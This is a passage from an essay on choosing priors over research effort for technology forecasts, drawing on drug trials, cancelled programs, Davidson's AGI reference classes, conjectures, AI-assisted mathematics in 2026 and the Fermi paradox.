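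They also counted a program as terminated if the company started no further trial within 360 days of finishing Phase I, with limits of 540 days after Phase II and 900 days after Phase III. They excluded programs that were still running, which probably makes drugs look less successful than they are. According to the trade group BIO, a successful drug takes an average of 10.5 years to get from Phase I to approval, whereas most failures come in the first two phases. The unfinished programs therefore include a disproportionate share of future successes.

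The approval rate also depends on the denominator. When Wong and colleagues counted only the main disease that each drug was meant to treat, the rate rose from 13.8% to 21.6%. Rates also varied by field, from 3.4% for cancer drugs to 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases.

These figures apply to individual drug candidates, not to whether a disease is treatable, and companies often try many candidates for the same disease. If ten candidates each had an independent 6.7% chance, at least one would succeed about half the time. A forecaster who wants a base rate for a technology needs to check whether the reference class consists of whole goals or single attempts at them.

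### Why programs stop

Weapons programs often end for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. McNicol found that 32 of the 58 cancellations came in 14 of the 52 years studied, during two periods when the military's procurement budget was falling. That is about 2.3 cancellations a year, compared with 0.7 in the other years. A program ended by a budget cut is close to the ideal censored case, because its cancellation is weak evidence of how much work remained.

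Difficulty still played some part in the cancellations. Unit costs had risen by at least 50% in 10 of 25 cancelled programs with usable records, compared with 43 of 156 completed programs. The true gap is probably larger, because the records for cancelled programs leave out any increase just before cancellation. When budgets fall, officials also consider how well each program is going before choosing which to cut. Survival analysis would therefore make these programs look somewhat easier than they were, but by much less than leaving out the cancelled ones would.

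Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of failures in drug development to biological causes such as poor safety or lack of effect, and the rest to commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons. They use the 77% to argue that animal tests predict human results badly, and several of them disclose that they work for organizations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives to it. The split itself comes from 36 sets of published figures, and biological causes were the majority in all of them.

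A drug that a company drops for commercial reasons is a censored case, but one that fails for biological reasons is not, because more money would not make the same molecule work. If the commercially abandoned drugs would have succeeded as often as the others, correcting for censoring would raise Chancellor's 6.7% approval rate only modestly, to about 8.5%.

The US attempt to build a nuclear-powered aircraft is harder to classify. It ran from 1946 to March 1961 and cost about $1.04 billion, according to a GAO review. Engineers ran jet engines on the ground with heat from a reactor, but they did not fly an aircraft on nuclear power or build a prototype.

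An official study in 1948 judged a nuclear aircraft feasible and estimated that it would take 15 to 20 years and $2 billion, according to *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a history of the program. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported that when President Kennedy cancelled the program, he told Congress that a first experimental flight would need at least another billion dollars. The program stopped before it had used up either the time or the money in the forecast, so its failure to fly does not show that the forecast was wrong.

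A year before the cancellation, a Defense Department advisory group had found no "fundamental limitations" in either of the two engine designs. But defense officials told Congress in 1959 that they had no general requirement for a nuclear aircraft, and a department study found that it would offer no substantial advantage over conventional ones. Kennedy's reason for the cancellation was that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. A first flight and a useful bomber should be assigned separate difficulties, because evidence that a first flight was achievable is only weak evidence about a useful bomber.

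For either goal, the forecaster should record a difficulty of more than $1 billion. In the running example, spending that much without success raises the chance that the technology is impossible only from 20% to 24%. The $1 billion also overstates the useful effort, because the program's goals kept changing. GAO found that the program had hardly or never used $17 million worth of major facilities for their intended purpose.

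Hardly anyone doubted the science behind the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after more than $2 billion of spending. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) lists the main reasons, including pressure to cut the budget deficit, poor accounting, little money from abroad and an estimated cost that had risen from about $4 billion to nearly $11 billion. Even a leader of the campaign to end the project called it "good science", though not affordable.

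The cancellation left Europe's Large Hadron Collider as the only candidate for a new machine of this kind, according to CERN's *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled*. Physicists used that less powerful collider to find the Higgs boson in 2012, as APS's *October 1993* recounts. It would plainly be a mistake to count the American project as evidence that such machines are impossible. Engineers had a detailed design, so their estimate of nearly $11 billion was a much better guide to the total cost than the fact that $2 billion had not been enough.

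The threshold model adds all effort together, but a team that revives an abandoned program may not be able to pick up where the old one stopped, because people move on and equipment decays. Some of the work may help other projects instead. The US Atomic Energy Commission said that the aircraft program's research on heat-resistant materials and radiation shielding was of great value to the space program.

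### Evidence from physics and nature

Physical theory can settle whether a technology is possible even when a record of failure cannot. A perpetual motion machine would violate the conservation of energy, so q should be close to 100% before anyone spends any money on one. When no known law rules out a technology, q should be lower, though an unknown obstacle may still exist.

An example in nature is stronger evidence, because it shows that at least one arrangement of matter can perform the function. Suppose such an example lowers q in the running case from 20% to 2%. After $10 billion of failed spending, the chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds is then 32% instead of 24%. After $1 trillion, it is 91% instead of 44%. A natural example matters most after a long run of failures, when impossibility would otherwise be a leading explanation.

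A natural example proves only that the natural version is possible. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight could work, but not that a machine could carry passengers at a price they would pay. The sun shows that fusion releases energy, but it confines its fuel with the gravity of its enormous mass, which no power plant can copy.

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight and argued that the evolution of intelligence should make people confident of building AI soon. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines this argument. In one version, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so the problem cannot be extremely hard, and engineers will probably solve it before long.

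Their main caution is about an observation selection effect. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The intelligent inhabitants of that planet will still find that evolution produced them. Every civilization that evolves will see the same thing whether intelligence is easy or nearly impossible to evolve, so we can't tell from our own existence which is true.

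The argument's strength depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason from their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This supports the idea that intelligence evolves easily almost regardless of the biological evidence, an implication that Shulman and Bostrom note some people will find objectionable. Under the main alternatives, the details of evolution matter, such as when each step happened and whether similar abilities evolved more than once. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve, but that the evolutionary evidence rules out many specific ways in which it could be, and so should make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

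The selection effect weakens the argument about difficulty much more than the argument about possibility. Human brains exist, however lucky evolution was, so some physical system can do what they do. Building another one could still take enormous effort. Even if intelligence was easy to evolve, concluding that it is easy to engineer would require separate support, such as evidence that AI researchers are good at finding shortcuts.

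One fallback for developing AI is to repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by five, ten or 25 orders of magnitude. The existence of human intelligence may justify a small q for AI, but the required effort remains at least as uncertain as it is under the widest priors.

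## How long breakthroughs took

An abandoned program shows only that its goal needed more than people spent on it, while a completed one shows how much the goal took, at least in years. Davidson lists 11 ambitious achievements by scientific and technical fields, which took a median of 75 years.

With one virtual success, a median of 75 years corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/76. Davidson's conservative estimate of 1/300 is much lower, partly because the list contains only successes. At 1/300, a field has a 20% chance of reaching its goal within 75 years, but about half of the listed goals were reached in that time. These two figures are consistent if researchers failed to reach three comparable goals for every two on the list.

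### Davidson's four reference classes

The list belongs to one of four reference classes that Davidson uses to choose a first-trial probability for AGI.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50 | Most |
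| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other high-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the ambitious technologies, Davidson works backwards from what seems a reasonable chance of success. A 50% chance within 50 years gives 1/50, a 25% chance within 100 years gives 1/300, and a 3% chance within 100 years gives 1/3,000. The 11 achievements make these percentages more plausible but do not determine them. Without a good reference class to show how often serious fields reach their central aims, Davidson has to estimate this by judgment.

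Davidson counts two transformative developments in 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, which is one every 5,000 years. Assuming that such developments are more likely in years with more technological progress, Davidson puts the chance in a modern year at 1/130. This is an upper limit for AGI, because AGI is only one of the transformative developments that might occur. The assumption about progress raises the limit almost fortyfold, and there are only two cases to test it on.

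To check for absurd results, Davidson considers the other transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020. He supposes that there were ten and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them will arrive in a decade. Each then has less than about a 1 in 200 chance of arriving per year. A first-trial probability of 1/100 falls to 1/200 after a century of failure, so the limit of 1/100 suits fields that have been trying for about a century.

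Davidson calls all these arguments "fairly weak", because the reference class may not be relevant, the data are poor, or both. He chose the four classes because he could get numbers from them, and thinks others could reasonably choose numbers that differ from his by a factor of three or more. Reviewers suggested alternatives, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. People have pursued some of these for thousands of years without success, so giving them much weight would lower the estimate.

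### Mathematical conjectures

Davidson considers conjectures the least relevant class but the one with the best data. The research group AI Impacts found conjectures on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports how long they stayed open, using survival analysis to include those that are still open. The results closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, so an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year.

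Including unsolved cases makes this better evidence than a list of successes, but the sample covers only conjectures that people remember. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the half-life look too short. They may also pay more attention to very hard problems, which would make the half-life look too long. Bergal warns that the last hundred years contain few data points, and the summary does not give the sample size.

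The exponential shape is surprising if conjectures vary widely in difficulty. Mathematicians should settle the easy ones first, so the yearly chance of settling each remaining one should fall. With a first-trial probability of 1/170, Davidson's model leaves 33% of conjectures open after 350 years, but the fitted curve leaves only 13%.

Growth in the number of mathematicians could explain the difference. Suppose that the difficulty of conjectures follows a Pareto distribution with an α of 0.2, and that the total effort spent on each one grows by 3% a year. Each year then adds the same amount to the logarithm of total effort, so the yearly chance of success stays at about 1 in 170 however long the conjecture has been open. The same curve would appear if effort were constant and every conjecture had the same fixed chance of being solved each year. A record in calendar years is therefore weak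 evidence about the right prior over effort unless somebody has also measured the effort.

### The atomic bomb and the Moon landing

Spending records exist for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and for Apollo, which put people on the Moon. In both cases, the number of orders of magnitude of spending between the first serious effort and success depends mostly on which effort counts as the first serious one.

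| Program | Starting point | Amount at that point | Total around the time of success | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | First US government grant for uranium research, 1940 | $6,000 | $1.9 billion | 5.5 |
| Manhattan Project | Budget approved by President Roosevelt, June 1942 | $90 million | $1.9 billion | 1.3 |
| Apollo | Total appropriations to mid-1961 | $1.1 million | $16 billion | 4.2 |
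| Apollo | Total appropriations to mid-1962 | $161 million | $16 billion | 2.0 |

The later starting points come after the government had committed to the goal and approved large budgets. The earlier ones are closer to the situation of a forecaster who does not know how hard a problem is, but they leave out work already funded by other budgets. For example, Apollo's figure for 1961 excludes earlier work on the Saturn rockets.

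Measured in years, both programs were very fast. The bomb took about five years from the first grant and the Moon landing took eight years from mid-1961, compared with the 75-year median on Davidson's list. Both programs crossed four or five orders of magnitude so quickly because they started with tiny budgets and the government then spent enormous sums.

A project's final cost is only a rough guide to its difficulty. The Manhattan Project paid for several ways of making bomb fuel at once, so a single well-chosen route would have cost less. More than four fifths of its money went to building and running the fuel factories, which is closer to predictable work than to research of unknown difficulty. The nuclear-powered aircraft cost about half as much, before adjusting for inflation, and never flew. The bomb's success therefore doesn't show that a couple of billion dollars is enough for an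 ambitious nuclear program.

### Do whole fields show logarithmic returns?

A field's returns to effort could provide evidence about how difficulty varies across its problems. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt assumes that a field's problems are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude of difficulty and that the harder ones are no more valuable than the easier ones. If researchers also solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of total effort yields roughly the same benefit.

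The result does not require researchers to know which problems are easiest. Cotton-Barratt also simulated a field that works equally on all of its 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of effort would halve as total effort rises from 1,000 to 2,000 units. In the simulation it fell only by a factor of 1.4, because the field was running out of problems and each remaining one received more of the effort. With 200 problems, covering a wider range of difficulty, the value fell by a factor of 1.9.

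The argument fails if a single discovery is worth far more than all the others, because the field's returns then come in a jump. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows such a jump in the chess program Stockfish, which improved fairly steadily from 2013, then became much more efficient in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks.

Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) uses drug approvals, quality of life, the history of research and experience curves as evidence for logarithmic returns in practice. Experience curves, which show how costs fall as total production grows, are difficult to use as a test because the result depends on how benefit is measured. In a typical curve, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage, so returns are logarithmic if the benefit depends on the percentage cut, but not if it depends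 on the dollars saved.

The same difficulty affects the best-known economic study of research productivity, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that it took 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years as it had in the early 1970s. Economists describe such cases with a more general version of the research model that Davidson used:

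growth rate of A = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, I is the amount of research under way, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and λ measures how much is gained by having more researchers work at the same time. If I grows exponentially, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. For chips this ratio is about five, so each doubling of research produced about five doublings of transistors. Returns to research are logarithmic if every doubling of transistors is equally valuable, but they grow faster than the research itself if every transistor is equally valuable.

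Drug approvals are a more direct test because each one is a separate success. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Under logarithmic returns, drugs per dollar are inversely proportional to total past spending, so that total should have risen about a hundredfold, or 8% a year. Drugs per dollar then rose modestly after 2010, whereas under logarithmic returns they should have kept falling. But newer drugs more often treated rare diseases, which have fewer patients, so a drug is not a constant unit of benefit either.

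These cases may also be unrepresentative. Erdil and colleagues explain that Bloom's team looked at many technologies but could use only those where they could match research to results. They left out the price of light, for example, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped to lower it, and they could not add up the relevant research. Erdil and colleagues also find a more basic problem. Often no measure of research effort explains a technology's progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). If effort and technology both grow steadily, we cannot tell from the data whether progress depended on effort or just on time.

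Even clear evidence of logarithmic returns would not be enough to choose between the two priors. If difficulties are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a problem picked at random from the field has a log-uniform prior. But with the Pareto prior from the running example, each tenfold range contains only 20% fewer solutions than the one before. A decline that small would be hard to notice over the two orders of magnitude that the drug data may cover.

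### Telling the two priors apart

In the running example, the chance that the next tenfold increase in spending brings success rises from 20% at $100 million to 50% at $100 billion under the log-uniform prior, but stays at 20% under the Pareto prior. A researcher could therefore test the priors by following many programs and recording what share of those still unsuccessful at the start of each tenfold range of spending succeed within it.

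A list of successes can't test this, because the number of successes in each range also depends on how many programs kept their funding. Suppose 1,000 programs start at $100 million.

| Range of total spending | Successes if difficulty is Pareto and funders cancel nothing | Successes if difficulty is log-uniform and funders cancel a fifth of the survivors after each range |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | 200 | 200 |
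| $1 billion to $10 billion | 160 | 160 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 128 | 128 |

The successes are identical. Only the record of cancelled programs and their spending could show which prior was right.

The test also requires many programs that have already spent a lot of money. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 33% success rate from a 20% one, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 80 programs that had spent $10 billion without success and were continuing. At $100 billion the rates are further apart, at 50% and 20%, so about 16 programs would be enough. Few technologies have had budgets near that size. Davidson's 11 achievements would be too few even if their costs were available.

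### Predictions made in advance

Past forecasts avoid one fault of a list of successes, because forecasters chose the goals before anyone knew which would be met. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications had come true, compared with less than half in every other field.

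In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research scored several hundred predictions by the science-fiction writers Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. Clarke and Asimov got a little less than half of their unambiguous predictions right, and Heinlein got about a third right.

A 50% success rate over 33 years corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/34, which is higher than even Davidson's optimistic 1/50. But forecasters mostly list things that already look achievable, and many of their predictions were much less ambitious than AGI. The success rate also depends on the field, and the self-driving car predictions that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders graded did far worse.

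We still can't infer the shape of a prior over effort from these scores. A technology that was predicted by 2000 but hadn't arrived by then is another censored case, since it may arrive in 2005. The forecasters also gave dates without saying how much work they expected, so a wrong prediction could mean that the problem was harder than they thought or that nobody paid for the research.

### What happened to mathematics in 2026

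The Millennium Prize Problems are another list of goals fixed in advance. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture (Pagel 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). The seven problems had been open for a combined 159 years since 2000, so the rate was one success in 159 problem-years, close to the 1 in 170 for conjectures in general.

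AI then helped to solve two of the remaining six within a few months. The first was the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe how fluids move. According to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026), OpenAI's agents solved it in 88 hours, building on earlier human research. The second was the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. If each problem had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, the chance of solving two or more of the six in a single year was about 1 in 2,000.

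The Riemann hypothesis went from a failed attempt to a proof in just over three months. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had tried and failed to prove it, though Claude made progress on a related problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. A forecaster who counted only calendar years would have started 2026 with a 0.6% chance of a proof that year, or about 0.3% after lowering it for 166 years of failure.

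OpenAI also released results on 372 open problems in October, which are harder to attribute to luck than one or two famous proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and counts 63% of the 372 results as full solutions. That is about 234 solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. At a rate of 1 in 170 a year, mathematicians would solve about 24 out of 4,000 problems in a year, so the release amounted to about ten years of progress. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's problems were not a sample of the conjectures on Wikipedia. But the results also included 90 problems from an AI-ranked list of the top 500 in mathematics, and solving 90 of those 500 would have taken 34 years at the same rate.

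The old rate came from a period when the amount of mathematical work grew slowly, and it stopped holding when AI could suddenly do far more of that work each year. Measuring effort in money instead of years does not solve the problem. Suppose mathematicians had already spent the equivalent of $1 million on a typical problem, and a forecaster had a log-uniform prior over the next three orders of magnitude. The forecaster would then give the next $1,000 about a 1 in 7,000 chance of success, but AI fully solved about one problem in 17. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this much thinking costs $100 to $1,000.

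Money failed as a measure because a dollar suddenly bought much more mathematical work. The cost per problem also leaves out the cost of training the model, which OpenAI paid once for all the problems. The effort was not always small, either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt. Forecasters need a unit that accounts for how productive the effort is, as effective compute is meant to do for AI research.

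AI may also allow a test that past research programs can't provide. The roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model did not solve far outnumber the 80 cases needed in the earlier example. If researchers gave one unchanged model ten times and then a hundred times as much computation on each problem, the share solved at each step would show whether the chance of success per order of magnitude rises, falls or stays the same. Epoch AI has built a smaller test that could be used this way, with 68 open problems and a default budget of $300 for each. At that budget, one of the five systems tested solved 3% of the problems and the others solved none.

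## How much the answer depends on the prior's shape

No record of past research programs is large enough to distinguish a log-uniform prior from a decaying one. How much the choice matters depends on which number the forecaster needs. In the running example, changing the prior's shape alters the chance that the next dollar spent brings success by a factor of less than three, but it can make the expected cost hundreds of times larger, or infinite.

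### Four priors on the running example

The table starts with the log-uniform prior used so far, which runs from $100 million to $10 trillion, and adds three alternatives. The first raises the upper bound a thousandfold, to $10 quadrillion. The second is a log-normal prior, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same centre ($32 billion) and standard deviation (1.44 orders of magnitude) as the original. The third is a Pareto prior with an α of 0.2, whose median after $10 billion of failure is the same as the original's.

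| Prior | Next tenfold increase succeeds, after $10 billion | Next tenfold increase succeeds, after $1 trillion | Next $1 billion succeeds, after $10 billion | Median total cost, after $10 billion | Average total cost, after $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box to $10 trillion | 33% | 100% | 1.4% | $320 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| Box to $10 quadrillion | 17% | 25% | 0.7% | $10 trillion | $720 trillion |
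| Log-normal | 43% | 72% | 1.7% | $150 billion | $12 trillion |
| Pareto, α = 0.2 | 37% | 37% | 1.9% | $320 billion | Infinite |

For the box priors, the chance of success during the next tenfold increase in spending is one divided by the number of orders of magnitude left. After $10 billion, the original box has three left and the larger box has six. After $1 trillion, the original has one left and the larger has four.

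The log-normal prior puts 63.6% of its probability above $10 billion, including 27.1% between $10 billion and $100 billion. If $10 billion has not been enough, the chance that $100 billion will be is therefore 43%. This is higher than the box's 33% because a bell curve concentrates probability near its centre. Only 14.9% of the probability lies above $1 trillion and 4.2% above $10 trillion, so if $1 trillion has not been enough, the next tenfold increase has a 72% chance of success. Under the log-normal prior, as under the box, each tenfold increase is more likely to succeed than the one before it, given that all earlier ones failed, but success never becomes certain. For the Pareto prior the chance is always 1 − 10^(−0.2), or 37%.

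The chance of success in the next $1 billion varies least across the table, because all four priors make it roughly proportional to 1/z and differ only in the multiplier. Some funding decisions are therefore fairly insensitive to the choice of prior. For the original box, Cotton-Barratt's stopping rule gave a break-even benefit of $2.1 billion a year after $10 billion had been spent without success. The other three priors give $4.1 billion, $1.7 billion and $1.5 billion. Even after $1 trillion, when the forecasts for the next tenfold increase range from 25% to 100%, the break-even benefits differ by a factor of only about four.

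The average cost, by contrast, is extremely sensitive to the upper limit y. For a box, it is (y − x)/ln(y/x). Raising y a thousandfold multiplies the numerator by about a thousand but raises the logarithm only from 11.5 to 18.4, so the average cost at the outset rises about 600-fold, from $870 billion to $540 trillion.

Lowering the box's lower bound from $100 million to $1 million would raise the initial chance of success within the first $10 billion of spending from 40% to 57%, but the table's first row would stay the same.

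For a forecast in years, the growth of spending can matter more than the prior's shape. Under the original box, after $10 billion of failure, the chance of success within ten years is 7% if total spending grows by 5% a year and 32% if it grows by 25%. This 25-point gap is larger than the gap between any two priors in the table for the next tenfold increase. The Bio Anchors forecast also went wrong mainly because of its growth rates.

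### What moves Davidson's forecast

Davidson varied the assumptions behind his forecast one at a time. The table shows results for calendar years, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and a 1956 start, except where a row lists a different value.

| Assumption | Values | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/50 to 1/3,000 | 12% to 0.5% |
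| Virtual successes, preferred range | 1 to 0.5 | 4.2% to 3.6% |
| Virtual successes, extreme range | 10 to 0.1 | 5.1% to 1.6% |
| Start date | 2000 to 1945 | 4.8% to 4.1% |
| Start in 5000 BC, all years equal | | 0.2% |
| Start in 5000 BC, years weighted by technological progress | | 3.1% |

The start date and the virtual successes matter little because they affect only the update on past failure, which is small when the first-trial probability is 1/300.

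A start in 5000 BC adds almost 7,000 failed years, but far less technological progress happened in a Bronze Age year than in a twentieth-century year. When Davidson weights each year by growth in French income per person, his stand-in for technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counts as only 139 modern years.

The number of virtual successes matters even less if the forecaster adjusts the first-trial probability to match. Suppose someone believes that AGI had roughly a 50% chance of arriving in its first 100 years. With one virtual success, this implies a first-trial probability of about 1/100 and an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. With half a virtual success, the figures are about 1/50 and 8.0%. Halving the virtual successes while keeping the first-trial probability at 1/100 would lower the forecast to 6.4%.

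These assumptions matter more when trials are percentage increases in researcher-years or computation, because both inputs have grown quickly and there are more failures to count. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers Davidson's high estimate from 15% to 9% for researcher-years, and from 22% to 13% for computation.

### Do the inputs drive the result, or the curve?

Davidson argues that his results come from the forecaster's views about difficulty, failure and the growth of inputs, not from the family of curves he chose. If those views stayed the same, he expects that any other reasonable family would change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two. As evidence, he compares his 4.2% with the 5.2% from a constant known hazard and the 5.3% from a flat distribution over years. The gap is wider with a first-trial probability of 1/100, where his method gives 8.9% and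 the other two give 15% and 16%. He calls the argument inconclusive and lists 11 families he had not tested, including the log-normal.

Davidson's central prior gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years and has a median of about 300 years. A log-normal prior with those two properties gives a 4.5% chance of AGI by 2036.

A log-uniform prior may be an exception to Davidson's claim. If it gives a 25% chance in the first 100 years, the chance by 2036 is 3.0% when the prior starts at ten years and 1.6% when it starts at one year. The second figure is well under half of Davidson's, because that prior puts half of its 25% in the first ten years and leaves little for the years after 2020. Davidson would reasonably reject it for putting too much probability on early success, but that is a judgment about the curve's shape. His claim holds for curves that already give similar probabilities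 for the early decades.

It fails more clearly in Davidson's earlier example of a forecaster who is sure that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ operations and 90% sure that 10⁴⁰ will be enough. The table compares a decaying prior that has one virtual success with a prior that spreads the same 90% evenly over the range.

| Computation tried without success | Next three orders of magnitude succeed, decaying prior | Next three orders of magnitude succeed, even spread |
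|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 57% | 14% |
| 10²³ | 36% | 16% |
| 10³⁰ | 20% | 25% |

Both priors fit everything the forecaster has said, yet at the start they differ by a factor of four. The decaying prior has such a long tail that it can leave only 10% above 10⁴⁰ by piling up probability near 10²⁰. It is also unstable. Raising the confidence in 10⁴⁰ from 90% to 95% raises the chance for the first order of magnitude from 31% to 49%, whereas with an even spread it goes from 4.5% to 4.75%. (Davidson writes that the increase more than doubles this probability, which is true only of the odds.)

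Davidson recommends against decaying priors for anyone with a real end-point in mind, so he has already allowed for this exception. But it affects how to read the close agreement among his forecasts based on computation. If the largest training run costs $100 million, a decaying prior starting from 10²¹ operations gives a 13% chance of AGI by 2036, and the log-uniform prior gives 15%. These two forecasts are close because Davidson built different assumptions about the end-point into the two priors. The decaying prior puts only 50% of its probability below 10⁴¹ operations, while the log-uniform prior puts 80% there. If the decaying prior also put 80% there, its forecast would be 30%.

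The two tests differ in where the forecaster's judgments apply. A belief about the first 100 years constrains the probability for the years from 64 to 80 fairly tightly, but a belief about 10⁴⁰ operations constrains the probability at 10²³ very little, so the prior's shape largely determines it.

### Priors with two peaks

All the priors so far are flat or have a single peak. A forecaster might instead think that a problem is either fairly easy or nearly impossible, with little in between. For example, there may be one promising method and no obvious alternative if it fails.

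Suppose the forecaster in the running example puts 22.5% on each of the first two tenfold ranges, up to $10 billion. Another 10% is spread evenly over the three ranges from $10 billion to $10 trillion, and the remaining 45% covers higher costs and impossibility. This forecaster starts with a 45% chance of success by $10 billion, close to the original box's 40%. But after $10 billion of failure, most of the remaining probability is on costs above $10 trillion or impossibility, so the chance of success in the next tenfold increase is only 6%, compared with between 17% and 43% for the four priors in the first table. After $1 trillion of failure, it is 7%.

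Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) analyzes two-peaked uncertainty in a different setting. It concerns the chance that a surviving civilization will reach a mostly great future, and how much people can raise that chance. One of its examples is a campaign to pass a bill in a city council. Even odds of passing might mean that the councillors are undecided, or that the mayor has already decided, the councillors will follow, and the campaigner doesn't know which way the mayor chose. Lobbying looks more useful in the first case.

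In its model, each unit of effort shifts the logarithm of the odds of success by a fixed amount. If the underlying chance of success is p, the gain from a unit of effort is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at even odds and close to zero when the outcome is nearly settled. Someone unsure of p has to average over its possible values:

expected gain ∝ mean of p × (1 − mean of p) − variance of p

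Uncertainty about p therefore always lowers the expected gain. If p is certainly 50%, the expression equals 0.25. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, its expected value is a third lower than that. With the Jeffreys prior, which has peaks at both ends and is Forethought's starting point, it is half as large. If the odds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10,000 to 1 against to 10,000 to 1 in favour, it is 78% lower. Widening that range to a million to 1 each way increases the reduction only to 86%, so the width matters about as little as it does for the next dollar in the running example.

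Forethought's best guess for a great future gives a reduction of about 60%. The essay is cautious about drawing large conclusions from this. It finds that clearly two-peaked distributions require somewhat contrived assumptions, and it treats even a twofold change as small given such wide uncertainty.

The effect in the running example is larger because the forecaster has already seen $10 billion spent without success. A two-peaked prior and a box can give similar forecasts before any failures, but the same failures then change those forecasts differently. Cotton-Barratt's 30% test can't rule out the two-peaked prior either, since that prior need not put more than 22.5% of its probability in any tenfold range. A forecaster who uses a smooth curve should have some reason to think intermediate difficulties are plausible.

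### The Fermi paradox

Wide logarithmic priors have also had a large effect on the Fermi paradox. The galaxy contains hundreds of billions of stars, so even a small chance of intelligent life around each one would seem to imply many civilizations, yet astronomers have found none.

Researchers often estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy with the Drake equation. It multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilization remains detectable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

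"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the problem with a simplified example in which nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion, or 100 expected civilizations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then less than 1 in 10⁴³. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

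For the actual Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues use log-uniform priors for six of the factors. For the origin of life, they use a log-normal prior over the number of times life would begin on a suitable planet, with a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean of N is 27 million, but N has a 52% chance of being below one, which they treat as the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. They put the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe at 38%.

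The prior for the origin of life produces most of this result. With every other factor set to the most optimistic value in the literature, the two chances are still 41% and 32%. Raising the median rate at which life begins by ten orders of magnitude makes little difference, because the lower tail extends so much further. The prior's width matters far more. If its standard deviation were five orders of magnitude instead of 50, with everything else unchanged, the chances would be roughly 30% and 1%.

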